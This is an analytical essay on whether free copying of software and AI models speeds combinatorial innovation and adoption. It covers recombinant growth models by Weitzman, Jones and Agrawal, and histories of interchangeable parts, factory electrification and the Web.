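# Combinatorial innovation in software and the speed of AI's spread

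## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Combinatorial innovation, or recombination, means making new products or methods by combining existing parts. The early motor car joined a petrol engine to a carriage. A ride-hailing app combines a digital map, a payment service and a phone's location sensor. Economists have written about the process since at least the 1930s, and more recently they have asked whether software speeds it up. Anyone with a piece of software can copy it at almost no cost, and anyone with its code can change it or combine it with other software. Some economists and AI forecasters infer from this that digital technologies, including AI, should go from invention to wide use faster than steam, electricity or the car did.

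Hal Varian, a Berkeley economist who was also Google's chief economist, summarised the reasoning in the lecture *Computer Mediated Transactions* (2010). Varian listed bursts of recombination, from standardised machine parts in the 1800s through the petrol engine, electronics and integrated circuits to the Internet. In each, many inventors had access to the same components. (A component is any reusable part, such as a standard screw, a piece of packaged code or a trained AI model.) Varian argued that the Internet differed because its components were "all bits". Programming languages, communication protocols and code involve no manufacture, inventory or shipping delay, so a new tool could spread around the world in seconds and developers in many countries could build on it at once. Varian had made the same point in an October 2008 McKinsey interview, *Hal Varian on how the Web challenges managers*,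 with more emphasis on the tens of thousands of innovators who can combine the same parts because the parts never run out.

This argument is about invention, and it explains why new Web applications appeared so quickly. Varian's prediction about use was that office work would become much more productive, but he gave no date or estimate. The wider claim that households and firms will also adopt digital inventions sooner needs further steps, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

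### Copying a library, copying a steam engine

A software library is packaged code that other programs load and use, so that programmers don't have to write their own. NumPy, for instance, gives programs written in Python fast arithmetic on large tables of numbers. A programmer can install NumPy on a second computer within seconds by typing one command, and the first computer keeps its copy. A mill owner in 1800 who wanted a second steam engine needed iron, an accurately bored cylinder, mechanics to assemble the engine on site, and coal for every hour it ran. Already owning one engine helped very little, since it could not drive mills in two towns.

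Economists call a thing non-rival when one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. A recipe is non-rival, unlike the meal made from it. But non-rivalry alone doesn't distinguish the software library from the engine, because the engine's drawings were non-rival too, and ten workshops could have built from one set. In *Digital Goods and the New Economy*, Quah (2003) separated non-rivalry from what he called infinite expansibility, meaning that people can make the quantity of a good as large as they like, as fast as they like, at no cost. A live opera is non-rival because one listener's enjoyment doesn't reduce another's, but nobody can make more of that night's performance at will. A computer program has both properties. Any copy of it is the good itself, whereas a copy of the engine's drawings still leaves the engine to build. Quah wrote in *The Weightless Economy in Economic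 Development* that software has these properties of knowledge and that the products of the eighteenth-century Industrial Revolution did not.

The speed argument rests on expansibility, which Quah called an idealisation. Networks have finite bandwidth, and social institutions and the limits of human capacity slow the spread of ideas however little a file costs. The law can also restore the scarcity that the technology removed. Goldfarb and Tucker (2019) point out in *Digital Economics* that copying at zero cost makes digital goods non-rival, but copyright still lets owners exclude people. Quah counted this as a real delay. Intellectual property rights encourage someone to make the first copy but then slow the use of what already exists.

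Open-source software is the main exception. Its owners let anyone read, change and redistribute the code, so others can fork a project, which means copying its code and developing the copy separately. In 2009, as Oracle was about to acquire the database MySQL, one of its creators, Michael Widenius, used its code to start a separate version called MariaDB. MariaDB began with all of MySQL's code while MySQL continued, which would have been impossible with a factory.

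### The argument as a chain

Laid out so that evidence can bear on each part, the claim has four steps.

1. Copying a component costs almost nothing, so many people can experiment with it in parallel.
2. More experiments yield more useful combinations.
3. Applications therefore arrive sooner.
4. People then adopt them sooner.

Each "so" and "therefore" hides a condition.

To experiment with a component in parallel, people need permission and skill as well as a free copy. Open-source licenses give permission, and many people have the skill, though considerably fewer than could download the file.

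The move from more experiments to more useful combinations is partly arithmetic. Suppose one team has a 2 percent chance each month of finding a particular combination, so its average wait is 50 months. If $n$ teams work independently, the average wait is $1/(1-0.98^n)$ months, which is about five and a half for ten teams and a little over one for a hundred. Going from one team to ten therefore saves more than three years, while going from ten to a hundred saves about four months. This calculation depends heavily on the teams being independent. Varian remarked that inventors working with similar components often make the same invention at the same time, and gave the telephone and the airplane as examples. Such duplicated work does bring obvious combinations sooner, but it doesn't help find a combination that nobody has thought to try.

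Whoever combines software also has to find out which combinations are any good. According to Varian, Google ran 6,000 experiments on its search engine in 2008 and made 450 to 500 changes as a result, or about one for every thirteen experiments. Google could do this because it had millions of users to test each variant on and could measure their response inexpensively. A hospital that combines two pieces of software has neither advantage, and testing the combination may well cost more than building it.

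Even if useful combinations become more common, they bring applications forward only by the time that joining parts used to take. If a project takes twenty months and joining the parts takes two of them, making that step instant moves the release forward by two months. The other eighteen go to security, data, legal clearance and the other work of turning a prototype into a product. Varian's partial answer was that small firms can now rent storage, hosting and development tools from large suppliers instead of building their own, which shortens some of that remaining work too.

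The last step, to earlier adoption, holds only where a shortage of applications was causing the delay. Often the cause is something else. In the 2008 interview Varian named attention as the scarce thing in the Internet economy, and ten thousand free applications make attention scarcer. A lack of physical equipment can also slow adoption. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives the example of electric vehicles, which have spread slowly because they need charging points and grid capacity. But the same chapter also gives what is probably the best reason to believe in the step, which is that users rarely adopt a technology in its original form. A stock-control system written for supermarket chains may need heavy changes before a corner shop can afford it. If adapting a product to its next user causes much of the delay, a technology that users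 can fork and alter should spread faster than one they can't.

### Three durations

Arguments about speed usually conflate the time from component to working application, from application to first use, and from first use to deep use. Diffusion, the spread of a technology among people, firms and countries after its invention, covers the last two. The textbook example is hybrid corn in the United States, whose spread from state to state Zvi Griliches traced in 1957. Its use grew slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off.

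The standard measure of first use is the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. WIPO puts the average lag for the telegraph at almost 50 years. The lag depends on what one counts as the invention. For large language models, WIPO counts from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and finds users in virtually every country within days. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design underneath such models, in 2017. Counting from then gives a lag of over five years, which is still short by historical standards, and most of it is the time between the component and its application.

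Intensity of use is how much adopters use a technology. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, show how to separate it from the adoption lag. They plot each country's number of telephone lines relative to national income over time. The curves have roughly the same shape but different positions. A curve further to the right means that telephones came later, and a lower curve means that the country has fewer lines for its income at the same stage. Over the past two centuries, poor countries closed much of the gap in adoption lags while the gap in intensity widened.

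So a measurement of one duration is weak evidence about the others. Half of all firms may report using a technology while it has almost no economic effect, as WIPO observes, if most of them use it minimally. A controlled trial in which programmers finish a task sooner measures how quickly they can make applications, but not whether anyone wants them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sorts the evidence on AI similarly in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do. Uplift studies, which are experiments on how much a tool helps people with a task, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the later stage in which organisations adapt. A rise in one is little evidence of a rise in the next. Narayanan's example is that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar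 exam questions.

Varian's own comparison shows how easy it is to confuse the durations. In the lecture, he contrasts the Web, which became popular within a few years of its invention, with the vision of interchangeable parts, which took well over a century to realise. The first period ends at early popularity, while the second ends when manufacturers had fully carried out the idea. Software may still have been faster on a like-for-like comparison, but this comparison can't show that.

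### Which steps hold for AI models

Many economists expect AI to be a general-purpose technology, one used in many sectors that keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. (The term means something else in computer science, where a computer is general-purpose in Alan Turing's sense because it can run any program, even if only one industry buys computers.) Much of a general-purpose technology's value comes from the further inventions, so the claim matters more for AI than it would for a technology that prompts few of them. AI also has no single date of arrival, because it has many uses. Software for reading X-rays and software for reviewing contracts may contain the same model, but each has its own three durations.

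The copying step holds for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight version of its Muse Spark model with 816 billion parameters, which runs on two high-end desktop computers, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. Two months earlier the company had released Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. Glimmer is an example of recombination because it is a derivative model, one that developers make by further training, merging or compressing an existing model. No one can undo the copying, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats that as the central risk of open weights, since other people can retrain a released model to get around its safeguards.

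The copying step fails for the strongest models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places in the Artificial Analysis index of model ability and open models held the next four, with an average gap of about four months between the two groups. Meta itself keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Many developers still build on closed models by sending requests to the owners' servers, so parallel experiment goes on. But they are renting the component on terms the owner can change, and no outsider can fork it. Even the open releases are less open than a library. Mozilla examined sixteen of them and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks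 for, so outsiders can modify these models but can't rebuild them. Every use of a model, open or closed, also takes computing power, a running cost that a library hardly has.

It is less clear whether more experiments with models yield more useful products. Quah called a digital good fragile if small random changes to its bits destroy its value, and robust if they don't. Ordinary programs are fragile, and a bad join between two of them often causes a crash. A trained model is fairly robust, which is why people can compress one by rounding its parameters and it still works. But this tolerance also makes faults harder to see. A product that joins a model to a company's records may run smoothly and be wrong one time in fifty, and somebody has to find that out before a bank or a clinic can rely on it.

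First use of AI has spread very fast, but recombination explains only a little of that speed. The Internet was already in place, generative AI runs on devices people already own, and WIPO adds that competing suppliers offer many of the tools free or cheaply. Under those conditions, even a chatbot that had never been combined with anything would have spread quickly. The claim is most doubtful for deep use, which Narayanan expects to take decades because firms have to reorganise and laws and norms have to change. The main reason to expect deep use sooner is particular to AI. WIPO raises the possibility that a language model, by explaining itself to new users and helping to adapt products to new settings, could ease the learning that held earlier technologies back. How much this matters depends on why firms are slow to reorganise. A language model is more obviously useful if they don't know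 how than if the people in them disagree about who should do what.

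## Economic models of growth by recombination

Economists have worked most on the second of the argument's four steps, from more experiments to more useful combinations. Their growth models start from a stock of existing ideas, specify how people combine them, and derive how fast the stock grows. The models differ in what limits invention, and so in how much free copying could help.

### Pairs and the cost of testing them

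Most of this work goes back to Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which compared invention to an agricultural research station cross-pollinating existing plant varieties to get better ones. In the model, any two existing ideas form a candidate for a new one. Somebody has to spend money developing the pair before anyone knows whether it is worth having, and only some pairs succeed. Weitzman's example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of the light bulb before one worked. A successful idea joins the stock of ideas and can be paired with any of the others, as the bulb was in headlights and desk lamps.

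With $n$ components there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten components give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950 and 1,000 give 499,500, so each tenfold rise in components brings roughly a hundredfold rise in pairs. If the research sector can test 1,000 pairs a year, it can test all 990 pairs of 45 components within a year, but not all 1,035 pairs of 46. With 1,000 components, testing every pair would take almost 500 years.

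Once that happens, the length of the list no longer affects how fast the sector adds components. If one test in a hundred succeeds, the sector adds ten components a year whether 5,000 pairs are waiting or 500,000. It also never catches up, because adding ten components to a stock of 100 creates 1,045 new pairs, more than the 1,000 it can test in a year.

The process looks very different before capacity runs out. In an example, the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas, assumes that 1 percent of pairs are viable, and lets researchers test every new pair in each period. The number of ideas is rounded down at each step.

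| Period | Ideas at the start | Pairs not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 |

The essay then sets a price of $1 million per test. US output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, enough to pay for 21 million tests a year. The tests in period 5 would cost less than a tenth of that output, and those in period 6 would cost seven times as much as the entire output. The explosion therefore ends in period 6, and from then on the number of tests depends on how much money is available for testing.

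The economy grows steadily if research spending keeps pace with it. Let $A$ be the stock of ideas, $Y$ output, $s$ the share of output spent on research, $c$ the cost of a test and $p$ the chance that it succeeds. The economy then gains $psY/c$ ideas a year. In the simplest case, output is proportional to the stock of ideas, $Y = bA$, and the stock grows at the constant rate $psb/c$, which does not depend on the number of possible pairs of ideas. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to process potential ideas into usable form, since they can always generate more potential ideas.

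This result implies that free copying of software speeds up growth only by lowering $c$ or raising $s$. Giving more people access to more components just lengthens a list that is already too long. If joining the parts makes up a tenth of the cost of a test, making that work free raises the growth rate by a ninth. To do much more, software would also have to make it cheaper to find out whether a combination is any good, as Google's millions of users did for its search engine.

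Steady growth in Weitzman's model also requires $p$ to stay constant, which is not guaranteed. Combining ideas might get harder because each new idea is built from earlier combinations. In that case growth can stop, provided ideas matter enough to the economy. If combining gets easier, growth can become infinite in finite time. Weitzman could only set out the conditions for each case.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of process to explain the Industrial Revolution, but in their version people combine the objects around them more or less at random, without a purpose, and occasionally notice that the result is useful. They argue that this tinkering has gone on for at least 200,000 years and was certain to produce a very long period of slow growth followed by a sudden takeoff. This pattern fits the long history of income well. But the model explains only why a takeoff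 happened at some point, not why it happened in Britain in the eighteenth century. It also predicts continued acceleration, whereas income per person in the richest economies has grown at a very steady rate for a hundred years. A model of this kind therefore needs something to limit acceleration, which in Weitzman's model is the cost of testing.

### The best of many draws

Combination is supposed to drive growth in Weitzman's model, yet the number of pairs drops out of the growth rate and ends up having almost no effect. This bothered Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) makes the number of combinations matter by changing what counts as success. In Weitzman's model an idea is either viable or useless, and progress means having more viable ones. Jones gives every combination a randomly drawn productivity and lets the economy use only the best.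 A light bulb is valuable mainly because it gives better light than a candle, and only slightly because it adds a second source of light.

Jones calls a combination a recipe and its components ingredients. Each of $N$ ingredients is either in a recipe or out of it, so there are $K = 2^N$ recipes. The quantity of interest is $Z_K$, the highest productivity among them. How fast it rises depends on how rare very good recipes are. Write $\bar F(x)$ for the chance that a single recipe has a productivity above $x$. Jones's theorem covers any continuous distribution in which this chance falls steadily as $x$ rises, and states that

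$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\Pr\left[K\,\bar F(Z_K)\ge m\right]=e^{-m}.$$

The proof starts with the probability that the best of $K$ independent draws is below $x$. This happens only if all of them are below $x$, so the probability is $(1-\bar F(x))^K$. If $x$ is chosen so that $\bar F(x)=m/K$, the probability becomes $(1-m/K)^K$, which tends to $e^{-m}$ as $K$ grows.

After $K$ tries, the chance that the next one beats the record is about $1/K$, with some random variation. Jones compares this to temperatures in Palo Alto. If the climate isn't changing and there are $K$ days of readings, including today's, each day is equally likely to hold the record, so the chance that today does is $1/K$. The theorem holds for any distribution, but the distribution determines how much better the new record is.

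For the exponential distribution, $\bar F(x)=e^{-x}$. Setting $K e^{-Z}$ equal to 1 gives $Z=\ln K$, which is also the most likely value of the best draw. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, the best of which is likely to be around 6.9. Twenty ingredients make 1,048,576, and the best is likely to be around 13.9. The number of recipes rises about a thousandfold, but the best value only doubles. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and adds about 0.69 to the likely value of the best one.

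Since the best result is proportional to $N$, it grows by a steady percentage only if $N$ does. Adding one ingredient a year raises the best result by 0.69 each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If the number of evaluated ingredients rises by 2 percent a year, so does productivity. Jones calls this combinatorial growth, meaning $K=2^N$ while $N$ itself grows exponentially.

Earlier work needed a stronger assumption. Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that an exponentially growing number of draws gives steady growth if the draws come from a Pareto distribution, in which enormous successes are fairly common. Jones gets steady growth from ordinary distributions, such as the normal, by making the number of draws grow much faster. But the growth rate depends on the distribution. With the normal, productivity grows at half the rate of $N$. With the lognormal, where the percentage gains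 are normally distributed, growth accelerates without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for life expectancy, good recipes are so rare that even combinatorial growth in the number of draws raises productivity by only a fixed amount each year.

In Jones's model, $N$ grows as researchers evaluate new ingredients, and the number of researchers grows with the population. In the simplest version, each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients a year, so $N$ ends up growing at the same rate as the population. Better tools let each researcher evaluate more ingredients a year but do not change the long-run growth rate.

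A one-time gain in research speed can still matter a great deal. Suppose the population and $N$ both grow at 1 percent a year, and a new tool suddenly doubles every researcher's speed. With the exponential distribution, productivity growth jumps to 2 percent and then drifts back towards 1 percent. Productivity ends up twice as high as it would have been without the tool, but the first half of that gain takes about 69 years. Over the next few decades, the transition therefore matters more than the long run.

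Jones tests the model on patents. Kortum's version implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, because each one is a large improvement. In Jones's version the improvements are small, so steady growth requires more and more of them. The US patent office granted about 390,000 patents in 2019, far more than a century earlier, and counts of academic papers have risen by 3 to 4 percent a year since 1970. Jones cautions that the meaning of a patent has changed over time. Rising counts favour Jones's model over Kortum's, but they are weaker evidence for recombination itself, since a growing research workforce would file more patents under almost any theory. Measuring how much inventors recombine requires different data.

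A more basic problem is that researchers seem to have more recipes than they could ever test. Going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds more than a million recipes, and going from 100 to 101 adds over $10^{30}$. If each recipe costs something to test, the steady growth in Jones's model disappears. Even if the number of tests doubled every year, which no research budget could sustain for long, the best result would rise by only 0.69 a year. That is 10 percent growth in year ten, 5 percent in year twenty and 2 percent in year fifty.

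Jones answers that perhaps only the good ideas take time. Chess players find strong moves among a rapidly growing number of possibilities without examining most of them. Jones also cites Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations hardly even occur to a mathematician.

Weitzman and Jones differ largely over how much it costs to reject a bad combination. Ordinary code is probably closer to Jones's case because a bad combination often crashes at once, while products built on AI models are probably closer to Weitzman's because their faults are harder to see.

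### Predicting which combinations will work

If sorting through combinations is the hard part, AI might do some of it. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) builds a growth model around that possibility. It separates finding existing knowledge from predicting which pieces of knowledge will combine into something valuable. Its example of the first is BenchSci, a service that searches scientific papers for compounds to use in experiments. An example of the second is Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might become drugs.

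The model gives each job its own parameter. Let $A$ be the world's stock of ideas. A single researcher can reach $A^{\phi}$ of them, where $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, so the share that any one person can reach shrinks as knowledge grows. From those ideas the researcher can form $Z=2^{A^{\phi}}$ combinations. The number of discoveries is then proportional to

$$\frac{Z^{\theta}-1}{\theta},$$

where $\theta$ measures how well researchers turn possible combinations into discoveries. At $\theta=1$, discoveries rise in proportion to the number of combinations. As $\theta$ approaches 0 the expression becomes $\ln Z$, the same logarithm that appears in Jones's exponential case, and more combinations help very little.

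Suppose the world has 100 ideas and a researcher can reach ten of them, which means $\phi=0.5$. Those ten ideas can be combined in 1,024 ways. The expression equals 6.9 when $\theta$ is zero and 62 when $\theta$ is 0.5. If a better search tool extends the researcher's reach to twenty ideas, output doubles to 13.9 when $\theta$ is zero, but rises 33-fold to 2,046 when $\theta$ is 0.5. Better access and better prediction therefore each increase the gain from the other. If $\theta$ is zero, two researchers who each know a different ten ideas produce the same total whether or not they pool them. If $\theta$ is 0.5, they produce about sixteen times as much by working together.

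Weitzman's model has two limits, the supply of pairs of ideas and the capacity to process them. AI relaxes only part of the processing limit. Processing an idea includes picking it out of the list and then turning it into something usable. In the model, AI helps with the picking, but developing the chosen combination takes as much work as before.

In the long run, better prediction (a higher $\theta$) raises growth only for a time, while better access (a higher $\phi$) raises it permanently. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and researchers never duplicate each other's work, raising $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.65 lifts long-run growth from 2 percent to almost 2.9 percent. Agrawal and colleagues say that $\phi$ depends on how much knowledge people have written down in a form that others can find. Software libraries fit that description well, because a programmer can use the methods inside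 NumPy without having learned them. On this model, the best case for software rests more on access to what others have already done than on the search for new combinations.

But the model assumes that the effect of better prediction is temporary. Agrawal and colleagues make $\theta$ fall towards zero as knowledge grows, arguing that the rapidly growing number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any technology for searching them. They acknowledge that if $\theta$ instead settles at any positive value, however small, the growth rate eventually rises without bound, which they say would break any reasonable growth model.

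The usual defence of the assumption that nobody can predict which combinations will be good is that there are too many of them. The psychohistory essay points out that 266 ideas have about $10^{80}$ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office alone sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses. No human or machine can examine every combination, but it may still be possible to predict where the good ones are, as skilled chess players do with moves. Whether prediction keeps working as the space of combinations grows depends on how regular the space is. If similar combinations tend to give similar results, a researcher can learn a lot about the rest from a few tests.

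More recent theory is divided on this. Bardhi and Callander (2026), in *Recombinant Search*, find that predicting the result of a new idea generally requires taking account of everything people have explored so far. The best strategy is to proceed gradually, combining a familiar idea from one field with a novel idea from another and entering at most one new field at a time. They report that this pattern matches the records of patents, drug discovery and scientific citations. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) is more optimistic about AI. In its model, combinations of distant ideas are harder to discover than combinations of close ones. Its conclusions depend on the assumption that AI speeds up the discovery of both, but helps proportionally more with the distant ones.

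Free components could also make researchers less adventurous. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas or whether the growing range of combinations sustains progress. The concern applies particularly to software, because packaged code makes familiar combinations easier to build than unfamiliar ones.

Two later papers by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl account again for the cost of testing. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023) models AI that ranks the candidates so that researchers run the most promising tests first. In the earlier example, 49 of the 4,950 pairs are viable, and researchers can run 1,000 tests. Testing at random would find about ten viable pairs. If the ranking puts 40 of the viable pairs among the first 1,000, researchers find 40 with the same number of tests.

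The gain may not reach anyone, though. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) treat discovery as a series of stages and find that better prediction can either raise or lower the demand for later testing. Suppose the 40 successes need a second, slower trial, and the laboratory can run only ten of those a year. It still finishes ten a year until somebody pays for more trials. The second trial is a bottleneck, a slow stage that limits total output however fast the others become. Prediction reduces the load on this stage only if it becomes reliable enough for people to skip some of the trials. Software production has its own bottlenecks, such as code review.

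### From growth to speed of use

None of these models gives a date for explosive growth, because their periods have no fixed length. The explosion in period 6 of the earlier example could be six years or six centuries away. The transition between the early and late stages is also hard to compute. Later economists extended Weitzman's model to describe more fully how economies invest in research, but the equations were so unstable that *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* could solve them only for a narrow set of parameter values.

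The models imply that new ideas arrive faster if testing gets cheaper, if more people test, if researchers can reach more of what is already known, or if they get better at predicting what will work. Software and AI plausibly do each of these to some degree.

Faster invention need not raise total output by much. In a 2015 paper, William Nordhaus asked whether rapid progress in computing could cause growth in the whole economy to take off. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or product can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs or products that improve slowly end up limiting overall growth. Based on evidence about these elasticities, Nordhaus concluded that such a takeoff was highly unlikely. Agrawal and colleagues replied that AI could instead change how people produce new knowledge in many fields at once. That would avoid the problem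 only if those fields include the ones that improve slowly.

The largest omission is diffusion. In Jones's model, output at each moment is the productivity of the best recipe times the number of workers, so every firm fully adopts a better recipe as soon as a researcher finds it. No firm has to hear about the recipe, pay for it, retrain its staff or get permission. Jones lists technology diffusion among the subjects to which economists could apply the mathematics in future.

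A century of steady growth is compatible with both slow and fast adoption, so these models are not evidence for faster adoption. A small change to Jones's version shows why. In the changed version, firms use the best recipe from some years ago instead of today's, and the frontier grows by 2 percent a year. With a 20-year delay, output is 33 percent below what the frontier would allow, and with a two-year delay it is 4 percent below, but it grows by 2 percent a year in both cases. Cutting the delay from 20 years to two would raise output once, by about 43 percent, and growth would then return to its old rate.

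## Case histories: machine parts, electric power and the Web

The growth models leave out the details of how technologies spread, which historians have reconstructed for a few cases. Interchangeable machine parts, electric power in factories and the Web all let people make new products by combining existing components, but only the Web's components were files that anyone could copy.

### Interchangeable parts

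An eighteenth-century gunsmith filed each part of a musket until it fitted that musket and no other. If all locks and triggers were identical, an owner could repair a gun by swapping the broken part, as Hintz explains in a history for the National Museum of American History. In 1785 Thomas Jefferson, then American minister to France, wrote home about Honoré Blanc's plan to make guns with identical parts. Americans still had to develop the skill to carry it out. Some parts had to be accurate to a hundredth of an inch, and according to the magazine Financial History (2023), more than a dozen gunsmiths and mechanics worked on the problem over several decades.

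In the early 1800s the US Army began experiments at its armouries in Springfield, Massachusetts, and Harpers Ferry, Virginia, and wrote interchangeability into its contracts with private gunmakers. Workers still finished many parts by hand. The National Park Service's *Making Guns* dates the first fully interchangeable machine-made weapons to the middle of the century, when the Springfield armoury combined new metal-cutting machines with a system of gauges. Getting from the idea to a working application therefore took about 60 years. The army then began using the guns almost immediately, because it had paid for the work and wanted them.

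Other users had to buy the machines. Robbins & Lawrence, an American gunmaker, showed its rifles at the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851. The British government sent a committee to America, and the committee ordered 152 metalworking machines for the armoury at Enfield, according to Invention & Technology.

Deep use of interchangeable parts took another 60 years or so. Remington, a maker of small arms, applied the method to sewing machines and then to typewriters, and Henry Ford built the assembly line on it in 1913. The usual estimate that the whole process took over a century comes from David Hounshell's history *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984). Varian relied on the book for the comparison with the Web; Lienhard, of the University of Houston, cites it for a "hundred-year effort"; and Brand, in *Maintenance*, draws on it for an account that ends with 16.5 million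 Model T cars. Because all three rely on Hounshell, their agreement adds little to his evidence. The process took 128 years if measured from Jefferson's letter to Ford's assembly line, but about half that if measured only to the first interchangeable guns.

To combine each other's parts, firms had to agree on sizes as well as make the parts precisely. According to Varian's *Innovation, Components, and Complements* (2003), about 240 companies entered the American car industry between 1904 and 1908. Suppliers wanted stable orders and car makers wanted the lower costs of large production runs, so they set common standards through the Society of Automotive Engineers. The dominant firms, Ford and General Motors, had less reason to join. Software also needs common standards, and the Internet's protocols are the best-known example.

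### Electric motors in factories

Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates its first use to drive factory machinery to 1883. In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower. But most factories took about 40 years to get the main benefit of electric power.

Before electricity, a water wheel or steam engine turned a long iron shaft that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts linked the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows beside it. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a third to three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts. The first factories to use electric motors replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, a combination that was easy to make but did little to raise output.

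In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. This arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was at most 0.75 percent of the total.

The larger gain came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. A unit-drive factory often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of a group-drive one, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But managers were free to arrange machines in the order of the work, so material no longer travelled back and forth across the building. Cranes could move through the space that the belts had filled, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric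 driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings and probably overstate the typical gain, but even a quarter of the reported gain would have been far larger than the saving on coal.

To get this gain, a firm had to change almost everything around the motor. Its old shafts and engine usually still worked, so few owners would scrap them early. It also needed suitable machine tools, but in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their product lines to unit drive. And it needed cheap electricity. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied most of it. A new factory could start with unit drive, but an old one often kept its shafts. One shoe factory in Maine was still running its machines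 from a line shaft in 1962.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. He remarked that an observer in 1900 could have said that dynamos were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both figures took roughly two decades to reach 50 percent. Devine gives the factory share as 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

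American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but they don't credit electricity alone. Wages in the 1920s were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had stopped. Expensive labour gave firms a strong reason to reorganise. Estimates of electricity's share of the gain range from a quarter to a half.

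Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. The study compared each mill with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between mills. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to mills that did not, and extra machinery and energy explained little of the gain in output per worker. This fits the idea that reorganisation mattered most, although owners who electrified may have been improving their mills in other ways at the same time.

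Damron also found that factories with steam engines were more likely to electrify than those with water power, whose owners had more invested in the old system. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped, but only within 30 kilometres. Free plans for a perfect electric mill would not have removed any of these three obstacles.

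The plans were openly available. Engineers debated group and unit drive in public from 1895, and Ford deliberately publicised the details of his production methods, which spread quickly in the 1920s. By then the grid, the machine tools and the money for new buildings were in place. Open knowledge probably sped up adoption at that point, but it had done little in the previous 25 years.

### From a research network to the Web

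The Web reached the public much faster, but it was built on an old network. The US Defense Department's research network, ARPANET, made its first connection in 1969. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP, the protocols that let separate networks exchange data. ARPANET switched to them in 1983. Tim Berners-Lee developed the Web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and opened it to outside users in 1991. In 1993 a group at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular.

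Pew Research Center surveys found that 14 percent of American adults were online in 1995 and about half were in 2000. How fast that adoption looks depends on the starting date chosen.

| Starting point | Year | Years until half of American adults were online |
|---|---|---|
| First ARPANET connection | 1969 | 31 |
| Published design for TCP/IP | 1974 | 26 |
| ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP | 1983 | 17 |
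| Web open to outside users | 1991 | 9 |
| Release of Mosaic | 1993 | 7 |

The usual objection is right that the headline figure for the Web leaves out the decades spent building the Internet, but electricity has to be timed from the same stage. Electric light took almost 40 years to reach half of American homes after Edison's first sales in 1882. The Internet took 11 years from around 1989, when the first companies to sell access to the public opened. Counting from the underlying research, electric light took about 90 years from Michael Faraday's generator of 1831, and the Internet took 31. The Internet was about three times as fast on either count.

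Part of that advantage came from equipment that people had bought for other reasons, rather than from software's low copying cost. Electric light needed new wiring in every house, while the Internet of the 1990s used telephone lines and personal computers that many households already had.

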